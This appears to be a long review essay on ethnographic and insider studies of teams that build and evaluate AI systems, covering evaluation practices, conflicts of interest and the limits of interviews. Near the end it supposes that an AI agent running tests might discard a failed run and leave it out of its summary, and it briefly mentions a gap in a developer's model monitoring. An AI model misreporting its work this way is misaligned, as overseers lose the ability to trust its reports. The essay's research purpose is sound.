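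From the mid-1980s, the anthropologist Diana Forsythe did fieldwork in AI laboratories among engineers who built expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's knowledge as rules. She later worked as an ethnographer on a project to build a program that would explain migraine to patients. In *Studying Those Who Study Us*, a collection of essays published after her death in 1997, she asks why computing firms hire anthropologists and what the anthropologists find once they are inside. In her account, the engineers tended to treat knowledge as something they could get from an expert in interviews and write down, which left out much of what the expert did without thinking. The people she studied could also be her colleagues or employers, so criticizing them was professionally risky.

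Samir Passi's job was the closest of the three to the work under study. Passi worked for about six months as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company while studying its data science team. *Trust in Data Science* (2018), which Passi wrote with Steven Jackson, shows how data scientists, managers and business staff came to trust or doubt a model when its performance figures were not enough to decide. A researcher needs some technical competence to follow such discussions, because people rarely stop to explain what a metric leaves out.

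An evaluation team would reward the same competence. A colleague gets the message that the grader is broken, hears what people say over lunch about the test, and has an ordinary reason to ask why a run failed, while a visitor sees someone reading a transcript.

Researchers employed by a company may still be unable to reach some of the people they want to study. *In the Walled Garden* (Scheuerman, 2024) draws on research that Scheuerman conducted both as an outsider and on temporary contracts inside technology companies. In one project, a company email address helped persuade employees to take part. But when Scheuerman and colleagues inside a large company tried to reach the people who label its data, they learned that the labellers' contracts ruled out contacting them individually. If an AI developer hires red teamers on similar contracts, its own staff could find them just as hard to study.

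### What the job costs

The most obvious drawback of working on the team is that it leaves less time for taking notes. Latour could write in his office at the laboratory without missing much of what happened around him. An ethnographer working as an evaluator with a launch date cannot easily take notes during an argument about their own test, and by evening may remember mainly the parts that concerned their own task.

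A supervisor also decides what the researcher works on, and so what they see. Someone assigned to cyber evaluations may learn a lot about capture-the-flag tests but nothing about how the company decided that a model had not crossed a biological threshold. The researcher would need the supervisor's permission to change projects to follow an interesting dispute, and might have to explain why.

Researchers who work for the team have a stake in its success, which can be hard to notice. A researcher who spent six weeks building a test will probably want it to be good, and so may record a colleague's doubts about it less fully than doubts about someone else's test. The researcher's own suggestions also become part of the events under study. If the ethnographer proposes the word "inconclusive" and the team adopts it, the ethnographer has to explain their own choice along with everyone else's.

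The Crooked Timber essay argues that ethnographers who go into large technology companies tend to think of themselves as perpetual outsiders, even as their work makes new markets visible to those companies. On this view, feeling distant from an employer is poor evidence of independence, because the employer can benefit from the research regardless of how the researcher feels.

### Interns

An intern has the same access problem as any new employee but less time to solve it. *Evolving Academia/Industry Relations in Computing Research* (2019) describes the usual doctoral internship in computing as lasting three months, often over a summer. That is long enough to learn the tools and perhaps follow one model through testing, but an intern could also arrive just after one release and leave just before the next.

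Low rank has some advantages for fieldwork. Staff expect interns to ask basic questions, and answering them can make people spell out assumptions that colleagues share but never state. Few people feel threatened by an intern. However, executives rarely invite interns to meetings about whether to release a model, and permanent employees who also missed the meeting are more likely to hear about it afterwards.

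The intern depends heavily on one or two people. The manager who assigns the work usually also writes the reference and has a say in whether the company makes a job offer. An offer is also financially attractive, since the average doctoral stipend in computer science is roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. An intern who hopes to be hired therefore has a good reason to leave an unflattering scene out of a paper, even if nobody at the company asks for this.

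An intern's dependence on the company can continue after the internship ends. *Evolving Academia/Industry Relations in Computing Research* notes that students often extend their arrangements to finish research they began as interns. Since companies have resources that universities lack, a student's degree may depend on staying on good terms with one. An ethnographer needs the company for access to the site, and sometimes to the notes. Scheuerman lost access to the data from one company project and had no permission to publish another study, which colleagues at the company had no incentive to help publish. An established researcher can recover from such losses more easily than a student who planned a thesis chapter around the material.

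Company co-authors further complicate the researcher's position. Interns often publish with the staff who hosted them, which is unremarkable when the paper presents a new algorithm. In a study of the team itself, however, the co-author may be the person whose decision the paper analyses. That person can correct a misunderstanding about what a threshold meant but can also ask for gentler wording, and readers can't tell which changes were corrections and which softened the account. The IBM intern who co-led the interview study of red teamers had an easier task because that study looked well beyond IBM.

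Internal review of publications can shape an internship before it begins. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that people who expected a refusal wondered why they should put time into a project at all. This is one anonymous person's recollection, but the reasoning would apply more strongly to an intern. An intern with twelve weeks can't put a paper aside and try again next year, as a permanent employee can, so they have to choose a topic almost at once and would be wise to pick one that will pass review.

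Permanent employees depend less than interns on any single job reference, and they know why the team abandoned an earlier test. They also have more to lose, including their salary, their reputation inside the company and their friendships with the colleagues they write about.

### A governance officer and eight colleagues

Simon Jarvers was both a researcher and the AI Governance Officer of a startup whose software trains and supports workers in industry. About ten people there worked in development and related roles. None of the company's products counted as high-risk under the EU AI Act, but its leaders wanted to prepare in case later ones did. In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) describe how the team worked out what the law would require of it.

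They used insider action research, in which a member of an organisation studies it while trying to change it. Unlike Latour, who had no plans to improve the Salk Institute's hormone assays, Jarvers was responsible for getting governance rules adopted, so the study's outcome also measured how well Jarvers was doing the job.

Jarvers first extracted 14 requirements from the Act and grouped them under six headings, including data governance, transparency and human oversight. Jarvers then met twice with the chief technology officer to adapt the list to the company and decide who would attend a workshop. In November 2025, three AI engineers, four software developers and a product owner met for 90 minutes, the most time management was willing to pay for. After Jarvers explained the law, the participants split into three groups. Each group took two headings and wrote down what the team already did,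 what the product needed and what the team might do next. Everyone then placed the proposals on a chart of impact against effort.

Participants filled in surveys before and after the workshop, and an outside researcher who helped run it took independent notes. The authors turned the proposals into specific actions, agreed a 12-month plan with the chief technology officer and followed the implementation for eight weeks.

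They found three patterns in how the developers saw the requirements:

- **Convergence.** The law asked for something the developers already wanted. The Act requires certain systems to log events, and the team wanted better logs in order to trace errors that customers reported, so one tool served both purposes.
- **Existing practice.** The team already met the requirement. An audit confirmed that the product told users when they were dealing with AI, and only the paperwork remained.
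- **Disconnection.** The developers saw extra work with little benefit. They rated the value of technical documentation beyond compliance as "negligible" and thought that formal risk management mainly served auditors.

On the chart, requirements that helped users or developers appeared as high-impact, while those that helped auditors appeared as low-impact and laborious. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos infer that teams may comply superficially when they see no benefit to the product. If evaluators at a regulated lab see risk reports the same way, they might run a test carefully but document it badly. This is a guess, because the startup was not testing frontier models.

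### Three problems of insider research

The two authors discuss their method using three problems identified by the action research scholar David Coghlan: preunderstanding, role duality and organisational politics. The startup case shows how each can affect a finding.

Preunderstanding means the assumptions a person has acquired as a member of the organisation, which can hide things a newcomer would notice. Jarvers had been working alone to translate the law into technical terms, and arguing for governance while colleagues worried about launches. Someone in that position might well come to think that developers would care more if they saw how the rules could help the product. The workshop then asked each group to list the product's needs alongside the legal requirements, which encouraged people to look for overlaps, and they found some. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos stress that participants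 placed the items on the chart without prompting from the facilitators, but Jarvers had already selected the requirements and explained the purpose of the exercise.

The disconnection pattern is more convincing because a governance officer, who would presumably have been glad to report that colleagues had come to value documentation, found that they hadn't.

Role duality means being a colleague and a researcher at the same time. With only eight participants, Jarvers could not make the survey fully anonymous, so people were giving their opinion of governance to the person in charge of it. One participant wrote afterwards that governance now seemed "less like a necessary evil". The comment may be sincere, but it is also a kind thing to say to a colleague who has just run a workshop on the subject. Seven of the eight agreed that governance requirements compete with product quality for time and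 resources, and this answer deserves more weight because it was less polite.

Organisational politics covers confidentiality and the researcher's own career. The chief technology officer approved the study and helped choose the participants. The company checked the manuscript for commercial secrets but did not review its conclusions. The authors say their research aim did not conflict with the company's interests, because they were asking whether collaboration helps and did not need to show that the company complied. They are franker in their positionality statement, where they acknowledge that Jarvers had a "professional stake in governance work succeeding". If the workshop had wasted eight people's time, reporting that would have been useful to other researchers but awkward for the officer who proposed the workshop.

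The two outsiders could correct some of this. The co-facilitator could watch for hesitation or resistance while Jarvers explained the law. Orestis Papakyriakopoulos, the second author, had no tie to the company, met Jarvers every week, and pushed back on claims that risked overstating the workshop's effects. This probably helps explain the paper's modest conclusions, including the warning that the change in attitudes may not last.

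Neither the co-facilitator nor the supervisor could do much about what happened out of their sight. The co-facilitator observed a 90-minute meeting. The supervisor had to rely largely on what Jarvers reported about the daily life of the company and much of the later implementation, and couldn't question Jarvers's interpretation of conversations that nobody had mentioned. Even with an outsider in the room, the participants knew they would be working with Jarvers the next day. The authors accept that such safeguards cannot remove the effects of being an insider. Having the outside researcher interview the participants alone some months later might have reduced those effects further.

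### An engineer on the team

*Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a team that included its first author. Ronivaldo Ferreira had been a machine-learning engineer there since January 2025, preparing data and training and validating models. The team was building a classifier to sort proposals that citizens submit to Brazil's national participation platform, which had received more than 60,000. The study covers 15 months of that work and examines where the system's requirements came from and how people decided that its results were acceptable.

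Ferreira collected 43 documents, including code, notebooks, presentations and meeting notes, and reconstructed 95 requirements and criteria from them. The team had formally recorded only 40% of these. Ferreira then interviewed six people who had been closely involved, showed them reconstructed episodes from the project, and asked them to confirm or correct each one.

These results are more directly relevant to evaluation than those from the startup. The team calculated technical metrics, but Ferreira and colleagues found no shared threshold at which the classifier would count as good enough. Domain experts looked at examples and asked whether the categories made sense, while others considered the political risk to the platform if the classifier performed badly. The documents contained 61 criteria for accepting or assessing the system, and only one recorded a domain expert's judgement. An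 outsider who read only the written criteria would have thought the team's decisions were much more technical than they were.

Ferreira's position allowed these records to be combined with interviews, including one with the director of the government body that had requested the platform, but it also meant analysing decisions in which Ferreira had taken part. The paper marks the interview passages that address the first author directly. In one, a data engineer says of the model's integration, "The inner logic of how you did it wasn't that necessary." Ferreira had written that logic, so it would have been awkward to ask whether anyone had needed to understand it, as an outside interviewer might have done.

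Jarvers had an outsider present at the main event. Ferreira conducted all six interviews and most of the analysis, so the main check came afterwards, when the second author reviewed the coding (the labelling of interview passages by theme). The review raised 41 points, 19 of which changed the result. It covered only six of the paper's seven main patterns, because Ferreira identified the last one while writing the manuscript. A reviewer can catch a mislabelled passage but can't recover criticism that an interviewee withheld. The authors acknowledge that participants may have softened criticism of colleagues or the government, and that they did not ask participants to check the interpretations.

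The team also used Claude Opus 5.5 to find relevant passages, draft summaries of the episodes and suggest how strongly the interviews supported each one. The model had some advantage because it had no colleagues to offend, but it worked from the material Ferreira had gathered, and Ferreira made the final decisions. In three cases, Ferreira raised the level of support from medium to high after narrowing the claims.

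One of the paper's main explanations for the project's difficulties is that officials endorsed the AI work without sponsoring it, so nobody with authority cleared obstacles such as a shortage of suitable computing hardware. This may well be right, but it also places much of the trouble outside the engineering team, and the paper notes that part of the evidence comes from an interested party. To its credit, the paper includes material that reflects badly on the engineers. Experts who examined a sample found the classification "still very far off", and a data engineer said that the team could not trace the source of its training data.

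### Whether membership gives better knowledge

Both papers present being an insider as a way to get access that outsiders rarely have. A stronger claim is that members understand a group in a way that outsiders cannot. The American sociologist Robert Merton examined this claim in *Insiders and Outsiders* (1972), when some scholars were arguing that only Black historians could truly understand Black history. Merton distinguished the view that only members can have certain knowledge from the weaker view that they have privileged access to it.

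Merton's main objection was that everyone belongs to several groups at once, defined by occupation, sex, class, religion and so on, and is an insider in some respects and an outsider in others. If only members could understand a group, then only women could understand women, only young women could understand young women, and so on until each person could understand only themselves. He was equally sceptical of the opposite doctrine, that only a detached stranger can see a group clearly, because strangers have loyalties and blind spots of their own.

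The two 2026 studies fit this argument. Jarvers belonged to the startup but was not one of the developers who would have to write the documentation. Ferreira belonged to the AI team but was an outsider to the political officials whose support the team lacked. An evaluator at a frontier developer may likewise know why a grader failed but not what the company's lawyers said about the result.

Merton also borrowed William James's distinction between acquaintance with something, which comes from direct experience, and knowledge about it, which comes from more systematic investigation. Working on the team helps greatly with acquaintance. An employee knows how it feels to question a colleague's test two days before a launch, and can tell when silence in a meeting isn't the agreement a visitor might take it for. But working there doesn't particularly help a researcher find out whether other teams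 behave the same way, or whether the test measured what its designers thought. METR's evaluator at Anthropic, an outsider who was given internal access, found a gap in the monitoring that the company's own staff had missed.

Merton concluded that insiders and outsiders should work together, but how much protection this offers depends on who can overrule whom. At the startup, the supervisor could challenge what Jarvers wrote. Collaboration offers much less protection if the outside partner is a junior academic and the insider controls the data.

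### Corporate influence and the case for accepting it

*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), a study of research on natural language processing, uses a definition under which a person has a conflict of interest if they must exercise judgement on someone else's behalf and have a loyalty, emotion or other interest that tends to make that judgement less reliable. The definition doesn't depend on the person's character or on whether they act on the interest. By this standard, any academic who also holds a company affiliation has a conflict, including an intern who has written a fair account of the host team.

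Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) argue in *The Grey Hoodie Project* that funding from large technology companies creates a conflict of interest in academic AI ethics, like the one tobacco funding created in health research. Their comparison is about funding, so it applies imperfectly to internships, where the student also does ordinary work for the company and learns from it.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives a better account of the danger. It describes "industrial selection", through which a company can shift a whole field without anyone behaving dishonestly. The company supports researchers whose methods and interests happen to suit it, and then leaves them alone. Those researchers get more money and better data, publish in better journals and go on to become editors and reviewers.

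Their argument about selection concerns funding and data, but a developer could select interns in the same way. Suppose it turns down a student who wants to study how launch dates affect thresholds and accepts one who wants to study how evaluators share tools. The second student may write an excellent and honest paper, but after ten years of such choices, the literature would contain much about tools and very little about launch dates. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give a related example from social media research, in which Meta had to approve every experimental design in a collaboration with academics. The project's independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission", which would also describe an internship in which a manager approves the research question.

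Defenders of these arrangements reply that researchers can observe some practices only this way, and the critics partly agree. Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not want a complete separation between universities and industry, because collaboration can give academics data they could not otherwise get. Scheuerman, who is equally wary of corporate interests, argues that audits of public models cannot fully reveal the practices that produced those models. Outsiders can interview employees, but recruiting them for a single study took Scheuerman about a year, even with contacts in the industry.

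*Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) reports a study that brought together 33 professionals who work on content moderation, the policing of what users post online. Lindsay Blackwell was a doctoral candidate who had also worked for Facebook, Twitter and two social media startups, and says this double position made the study possible. Blackwell initially approached only existing contacts, because talking to a researcher could put their jobs at risk. Of the 17 participants who chose to remain anonymous, 11 were full-time employees of major technology companies at the time, and many of them might have ignored an email from a stranger.

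The study was not an ethnography. Its participants freely criticised their industry, describing companies that pursued growth at the expense of safety and gave moderation too few resources, so a career in the industry evidently did not stop Blackwell from publishing an unflattering account. Blackwell's professional network strengthened the sample but also caused some of its gaps. Blackwell reports that workers in more precarious jobs were missing, partly because taking part was risky for them and partly because they were outside that network.

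## What observation of evaluation work records

A researcher who joins a team, as a visitor or an employee, spends much of the time listening to people talk about scores. To turn that talk into a finding, the researcher jots down a few words during meetings, expands them into full field notes, writes memos on what the notes might mean, labels passages by theme (coding), and compares them with documents and interviews. Each step discards some detail and adds some interpretation.

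*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* describes these steps in unusual detail. Between June and August 2025, its first author, Annalisa Szymanski, joined three developers at a private American university who were building a chatbot to advise instructors on teaching. The developers worked with consultants from the university's teaching centre, who served as the experts on what good advice looks like.

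Szymanski observed the team for 70.8 hours over 12 weeks, an average of 5.9 hours a week. The team met for half an hour every day and held two more meetings each week, of 30 and 75 minutes, with its main contact at the centre. Attending all of these would have taken about 4.25 hours a week, so Szymanski probably spent most of the observation time in scheduled meetings. Szymanski also had access to the team's Slack channels, emails and shared documents, which helped to cover the rest of the week. Near the end, Szymanski interviewed all three developers, the main contact and several of the experts.

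### Following one change to a rubric

The team compared its chatbot with a standard GPT model. Another language model, the judge, scored both against a rubric of written criteria. The technical lead said in an interview that when most scores on a criterion were perfect, the team suspected it was unimportant and tried another that might distinguish the two models. The rule comes from that interview, but the notes below are invented to show how the study's procedure would handle one use of it.

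In the meeting, the researcher only has time to write something like "clarity all 10s, drop? try follow-up questions". Szymanski expanded such jottings the same day under seven headings: actors, activities, artifacts, decision points, rationales, tensions or trade-offs, and follow-ups. The expanded note would record that the technical lead proposed the change while a table of scores was on the screen, that the others agreed, and that nobody asked whether instructors need clear answers even if both models already give them. Fixed headings make omissions visible, since an empty entry under "rationales" means nobody gave a reason. They can also mislead, because a researcher with a space to fill under "decision points" may record a decision when the team changed course without making one.

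At the end of the week, the researcher writes in a memo that the team may value a criterion only if the models perform differently on it. Szymanski reread earlier memos to check whether the interpretation was drifting and to sharpen questions for later observations and interviews. If the idea in the new memo is right, the team should also lose interest in criteria that both models fail equally badly, and the researcher can watch for that.

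The next step is coding. The study's first codes included "refining evaluation criteria", which Szymanski grouped with related codes into subthemes and then into broader themes. This code would probably apply to both the clarity note and a note about an expert rewording a vague criterion. Giving both notes the same code loses information, because rewording a criterion and removing one can have very different effects on the result. Szymanski led the coding and discussed it regularly with the co-authors, but the team did not formally measure whether two people would apply the same codes.

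The researcher then checks the note against the documents. If "clarity" appears in one draft of the rubric and is missing from the next, the drafts confirm the change and roughly date it. If it is still there a month later, the team had talked about dropping it but had not done so. In an interview, the technical lead can explain the general rule behind the decision, although by then the lead may remember the rule as tidier than it was.

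This evidence would support the claim that the team chose criteria partly because they separated the models. Showing that the team chose them to make its own chatbot look better would require further evidence that people checked which model was ahead before deciding. Even without that motive, the choice can affect the published result. Suppose both models score 10 on six of ten criteria, and on the other four the chatbot averages 8 and its rival 6. The chatbot leads by 9.2 to 8.4 over all ten criteria, but by 8 to 6 if the team drops the six on which both models scored 10.

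In its account of the team's practices, the paper quotes participants but not field notes. Readers learn the rule in the technical lead's words but never see the team apply it to a particular criterion. A few dated excerpts from the notes would have made it easier to tell what the 70.8 hours of observation added to the interviews.

### Four practices and the final report

Szymanski and colleagues found four practices. A final evaluation report would probably have left out most of the first and only partly described the other three.

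The first was finding workarounds to collect data. The developers wanted recordings of real consultations, both to train the chatbot and as a standard for judging it. They gave up on this because recording would have burdened the centre and might have changed the consultations. They then staged some conversations, but could recruit only four participants, and the transcripts needed a lot of cleaning. Finally they built a simulator that played an instructor with a problem, and 18 experts typed replies to it, producing more than 130 dialogues. A report would probably start with those dialogues and call them expert data. It probably wouldn't mention that one expert could manage only two or three at a time and picked the scenarios that seemed more interesting.

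The second practice was augmentation, which means generating artificial examples from real ones. The team decided that the experts' dialogues were too few for training, so it produced 1,000 synthetic ones modelled on them. A report would give that number but might well omit that the team had no time to evaluate the synthetic dialogues directly and looked only at the output of the chatbot trained on them.

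Third, the team developed its criteria with experts. The developers drafted a rubric from online advice about good practice, and experts revised it in three 90-minute workshops. The experts disagreed with some of the judge's scores, but they could not change a criterion and see the scores update, so they made only minor edits. One expert took a while to understand that the task was to assess the criteria, which the judge would then use to assess the chatbot. The team could truthfully report that the criteria were "co-developed with experts", but that would suggest more influence than the experts had.

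The fourth practice was a hybrid evaluation by experts, developers and the judge. Experts found it tedious to read and rate whole conversations, so the developers took over, confident that the workshops had taught them how an expert would apply the criteria. They also tried different prompts for the judge until its rankings came closer to those of the experts and developers. A report could truthfully say that the judge broadly agreed with human raters, but readers would also need to know that some of those raters had built the chatbot and that the team had adjusted the judge to agree with them.

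### An audit trail kept by an ethnographer

Wu studied an earlier stage, when people were still deciding what a good output would be. The AI lab in Belgrade belongs to a Swiss-Maltese foundation that supports small and developing states in diplomacy. Wu observed it from October to December 2023 as a paid intern, on two trips to Belgrade and in online meetings. The lab was building a system to transcribe and summarise sessions at international conferences.

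The lab needed to define a summary before it could tell a model how to write one, so it asked several people. A linguist broke conversations down into questions and answers. A debater treated the answers as arguments with supporting facts. The foundation's lead reporter, who had covered the same annual forum for years, wanted only what was new. Wu, who had attended a handful of conferences, drew flowcharts of a typical panel discussion and wrote a script telling a model to extract information accordingly. A summary could satisfy the debater and be useless to the reporter, so any single score for "summary quality" would depend on whose definition the lab adopted. Wu acknowledges that one of those definitions came partly from the ethnographer.

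The lab's manager worried that the system's chatbot would retrieve sentences without their context. It might find a remark by Donald Trump and miss whether he was president when he made it. The manager called this a performance problem. Wu considers it an ethical problem too, because users could mistake a personal opinion for American policy, and concludes that every design decision about a model is both technical and ethical. That conclusion is too broad to give much help to an auditor who has to pick five decisions out of five hundred. But because Wu recorded observations separately from reflections, a reader could accept the account of the manager's worry and reject the conclusion.

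Wu draws on this fieldwork to propose the ethnographic audit trail. An ordinary audit trail, like the ones aircraft makers keep for commercial planes, logs the steps people took to build a system. Version control software similarly records every change to code. A social researcher or ethicist based in the lab would keep a separate chronological record of the circumstances of each important decision, including who influenced it and what alternatives people rejected. If the chatbot team dropped "clarity", version control could show when the line disappeared, while the ethnographer's record would show that the scores were all perfect and that nobody mentioned the users. Auditors could later use the record as evidence, and it might reveal risks missing from their checklists.

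Wu is frank about the obstacles:

- **No trial.** Wu's paper proposes the method but does not test it.
- **Too many changes.** Software can log every altered line, but a person can't record the context of each one. The ethnographer has to guess which changes will turn out to matter.
- **Cost.** A person in the lab costs more than an automated check, and the results are hard to compare across labs. Wu therefore recommends the method mainly for new, fast-moving or high-stakes uses of AI.
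- **Access.** Labs may not want an outsider around valuable technology. Wu noticed a "skill-to-access" ratio, meaning that the lab shows more to people who can program well enough to help with difficult tasks.

An ethnographer's audit trail may also be hard to verify. Wu could not keep copies of the technical material for publication because the lab's research was still under way. If the same restriction applied to an audit trail, outsiders would have to rely on the ethnographer's word that the record matched the code. Wu also hopes ethnographers will present their findings to the lab and encourage it to discuss ethics. This could well improve the lab's work, but the ethnographer would then be influencing the decisions the trail is supposed to document.

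### How people make benchmarks and thresholds

*Pixels and Weights* (Engdahl, 2025), a sociology dissertation from Lund University, examines how researchers from a large technology company and several universities built a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, in this case computer vision models, which interpret images. Almost a thousand people in several countries filmed their daily activities for the project with wearable cameras. Engdahl followed the project for 14 months, mostly online, using interviews, recorded workshops, instructions for annotators, and the project's forum and code repository.

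Engdahl found a good deal of preparation behind the footage, which the project described as unscripted and captured "in the wild". The researchers took their initial list of daily activities from an American government survey and used it to screen volunteers, including those in other countries. Some volunteers negotiated additions, such as rock climbing. Staff showed volunteers how to film, limited the time for some activities and asked them to keep tattoos out of view where possible. Annotators at two companies in the Global South then wrote about four million sentences describing the footage, following detailed guidelines with sample answers.

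A high score on this benchmark therefore shows that a model can recognise activities that researchers chose partly from an American survey and that volunteers agreed to film. That may still be a good test, and the project's own documents mentioned the survey. The fieldwork adds an account of the negotiations through which people in other countries came to fit the list. The benchmark also kept changing after its release as its creators corrected errors that outside scientists reported. Anyone comparing an old score with a new one would need to know which version produced each score.

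Engdahl also spent a month on site at an academic AI laboratory in North America, where people often assessed models by looking at the outputs together. In one discussion, a member noticed that a model reconstructing a scene had turned one building into two. In another, a scientist asked whether an S-shaped movement in an animation came from the training data or whether the model had learned to generate it. The animation's creator had written the movement by hand and had not checked whether it was also in the training data. Evaluators likewise need to ask where a model's impressive ability comes from, because the source may be the prompts, tools or code built around the model.

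The laboratory's members called some technical fixes "tricks" and others "hacks". One told Engdahl that people say "hack" to talk down an idea and "trick" to be neutral. The choice of word could influence whether a group adopted a method, but papers rarely mention it. Another scientist said that the field has a lot of unpublished knowledge, partly because the people who write the papers find it obvious.

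Hansen et al. studied a BBC team that builds recommender systems, which suggest things for people to watch, read or listen to. The team used metrics and people's judgements to set provisional thresholds for an acceptable system, then ran A/B tests, in which different users get different versions. The researchers found that after the results came in, the team negotiated what they meant by readjusting the thresholds for "good enough" to suit competing goals and constraints.

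The BBC's own account, *Recommenders with Values*, helps explain why. It reports that public service values are hard to measure with specific metrics, so the data scientists had no clearly defined quantity to maximise. The fieldwork shows how a team made decisions without such a measure. Moving a threshold after a test can be reasonable if the team chose the first one with little evidence. It becomes a problem when the final report gives only the last threshold, because readers will assume that the team set it in advance.

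Tools also affect what people measure. Hansen and Luitse (2024), in *The Politics of Machine-Learning Evaluation*, report that the BBC built visualisation tools so that editorial staff could comment on recommendations. The tools made some features of a system easy to see and hid others. Hansen and Luitse also mention that Kaggle, an AI competition platform, gives organisers a preset list of metrics. At a Dutch medical centre, developers said that PyTorch, a common programming framework, has requirements that shape how they build and evaluate their applications. The evidence from the medical centre is one sentence long and includes no example of a result that would have come out differently, so it is best treated as a lead for further fieldwork.

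### What could carry over to frontier safety teams

None of these sites is a safety evaluation team at a frontier developer. Neither the university's chatbot team nor the BBC's recommender team had to decide whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Their failures would have smaller consequences, such as an instructor getting bad advice or someone watching a dull programme.

Some of the findings probably carry over to other teams because they depend on common tools and shortages. Any team that uses a language model as a judge can adjust the judge until it agrees with people, and any team whose experts are expensive or tired will be tempted to replace them with its own staff. This substitution would matter more for a test of knowledge about biological weapons than it did for teaching advice, because a developer who has watched biologists work for a few days may not notice the missing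 step that makes a dangerous protocol fail.

The habit of discounting a criterion that every model passes could also carry over to tests of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic said something similar when it described its influence-campaign test as saturated. Perfect scores are merely uninformative when comparing two chatbots, but on a dangerous-capability test they may be the result the evaluators feared, and dropping the test would remove a warning.

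It is less clear whether thresholds move at frontier developers as they did at the BBC. A developer that publishes its thresholds beforehand can't quietly change them, though its staff can still argue about whether a score crossed one. Szymanski's access is the least likely part to be repeated at a frontier developer. She could read all the communications of a three-person team, and some of the experts said they would have been less comfortable helping a commercial company.

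### Where observation fails

People do much evaluation work silently at a screen. Engdahl sat beside a scientist who would go quiet for a while and then sum up what had happened. At other times the scientist tried "live reporting", describing the work while doing it. This helps, but narration probably slows people down, and they choose what to mention. Digital traces are a useful check on these accounts. Engdahl also read the records of changes and problems that projects kept on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Such records can show that someone altered a grader late at night, and the fieldworker can ask about that change the next morning.

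Work done by AI agents is harder to observe. An agent can run tests overnight, and nobody can sit next to it and ask what it is thinking. Its logs may be incomplete or too long to read, and the outside evaluators at OpenAI had to give much of their reading to other agents. None of the fieldwork above follows a team whose agents do most of the testing. A fieldworker could still watch the people who direct the agents and record who writes the instructions, which summaries people open, and what happens when a summary looks wrong. But if an agent discards a failed run and leaves it out of its summary, the fieldworker would miss it too.

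A fieldworker who can't attend a closed meeting can still partly reconstruct it by asking people beforehand what they expect, comparing the document from before the meeting with the one from after, and interviewing those who attended. If the draft's conclusion was that a model crossed a threshold and the final version's is "inconclusive", the fieldworker can show that somebody changed it and roughly when. The documents won't show who argued for the change or what convinced the others, and the people who attended may give conflicting accounts. A careful researcher would report the change and leave the reason open.

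People may also behave differently because someone is watching, which is known as the observer effect. The chatbot's developers learned that recording consultations might alter the conversations and damage trust. Among the people who filmed themselves for the vision benchmark, one mentioned "performance anxiety", and another said that wearing the camera was a challenge at first but became familiar as the days passed. The usual reply is that people relax if the researcher stays long enough, and the second comment supports it. But these volunteers were talking to the project that had recruited them and filming ordinary activities, and an evaluator who might have missed a serious risk has more reason to stay on guard.

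Szymanski and colleagues see an advantage in the developers knowing they were being studied, saying that it encouraged them to reflect on their work. It also means that the researcher's presence changed how the team talked, probably by making people more careful. Evidence of shortcuts is therefore more convincing than evidence of diligence. The team left its synthetic data unchecked even with a researcher in its meetings, so it would probably have done the same without one. A fieldworker with access to old messages could test for the effect more directly by comparing how the team discussed problems before and after the fieldwork began.

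Finally, the fieldworker may not understand what people are doing. Engdahl wrote down confusing terms and looked into them if they came up again elsewhere. This is a sensible way to learn a field's vocabulary, but it favours what people mention often. A fieldworker using it at Anthropic could easily have missed the single setting that switched off part of the company's monitoring if someone had mentioned it only once. Technical training helps, and Szymanski already had extensive experience of evaluating language models with experts. Asking a specialist to read the notes also helps, if the company allows it.

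Sometimes the people a fieldworker observes do not understand the system either. In *Designing What's News*, Hansen describes sitting with a data scientist at a news organisation and looking at a spreadsheet of users' past clicks and an algorithm's recommendations based on those clicks. They tried to work out whether the recommendations were good, and it became a "guessing game". A fieldworker who assumed that only they were confused might have left this out of the notes, and so failed to record that the data scientist was guessing too.

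## Interviews with evaluators, developers and regulators

Most research on how people evaluate AI relies on interviews, which can leave out details of how the work was done. A month after the guessing game with the spreadsheet, Hansen's data scientist might have told an interviewer that the team "reviewed the recommendations against user data". That would have been true, but it would have left out the guessing.

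### Three uses of one answer

Suppose an evaluator tells an interviewer, "We held the launch back because the biology result worried us." A researcher could use this sentence as evidence that the company delayed a planned launch because of a test result. The researcher could also use it as evidence that the evaluator believes a test can stop a launch at this company, or as an example of how evaluators justify their work, in this case by citing an occasion when it made a difference.

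An evaluator's statement in an interview is good evidence of how they justify the work, because they are justifying it to the interviewer, though they might put it differently to a manager. It is also fairly good evidence of what they believe. People can misstate what they think, but nobody else is better placed to report it.

Interviews are weakest as evidence of what happened. For an account to be reliable, the evaluator must have been able to see the decision, understood it and remembered it correctly, and must be willing and allowed to describe it. An evaluator who missed the launch meeting may be repeating what they heard from a colleague who also wasn't there. The interviewer usually can't tell from the conversation which of these conditions has failed, since people are often as confident about a false memory as a true one.

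### Sociologists on talk and behaviour

Howard Becker and Blanche Geer made the classic case for observation over interviews in *Participant Observation and Interviewing* (1957). They had been following medical students in Kansas, and they argued that while an interviewer gets only people's explanations of an event, the most complete evidence comes from someone who sees the event and what comes before and after it, and who hears people explain it along the way.

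One of their examples is the word "crock", which the students used for certain patients. An interviewer might have taken it as a general insult. By asking about particular patients on the ward, the observer learned that it meant someone with many complaints but no physical disease, from whom a student could learn little medicine. Evaluators also use words like this, such as "saturated" for a test or "cheated" for a model, and an interviewer who doesn't ask about particular cases may not learn which ones the team would include.

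Becker and Geer also thought that interviewees leave out things they are unwilling to discuss or consider too ordinary to mention, and that people in an institution can have a distorted view of it. They wanted interviewers to know what they were likely to miss, not to stop interviewing. Martin Trow replied in the same year that no method is best in general and that researchers should choose one to suit the problem they are studying.

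Colin Jerolmack and Shamus Khan revived the argument in *Talk Is Cheap* (2014). They called the mistake of inferring how people behave in a situation from what they say about it the "attitudinal fallacy". The best-known illustration dates from the early 1930s, when the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple. They visited 251 hotels and restaurants, and only one refused to serve them. LaPiere later wrote to the same establishments to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests. Of the 128 that replied, more than 90% said they would not.

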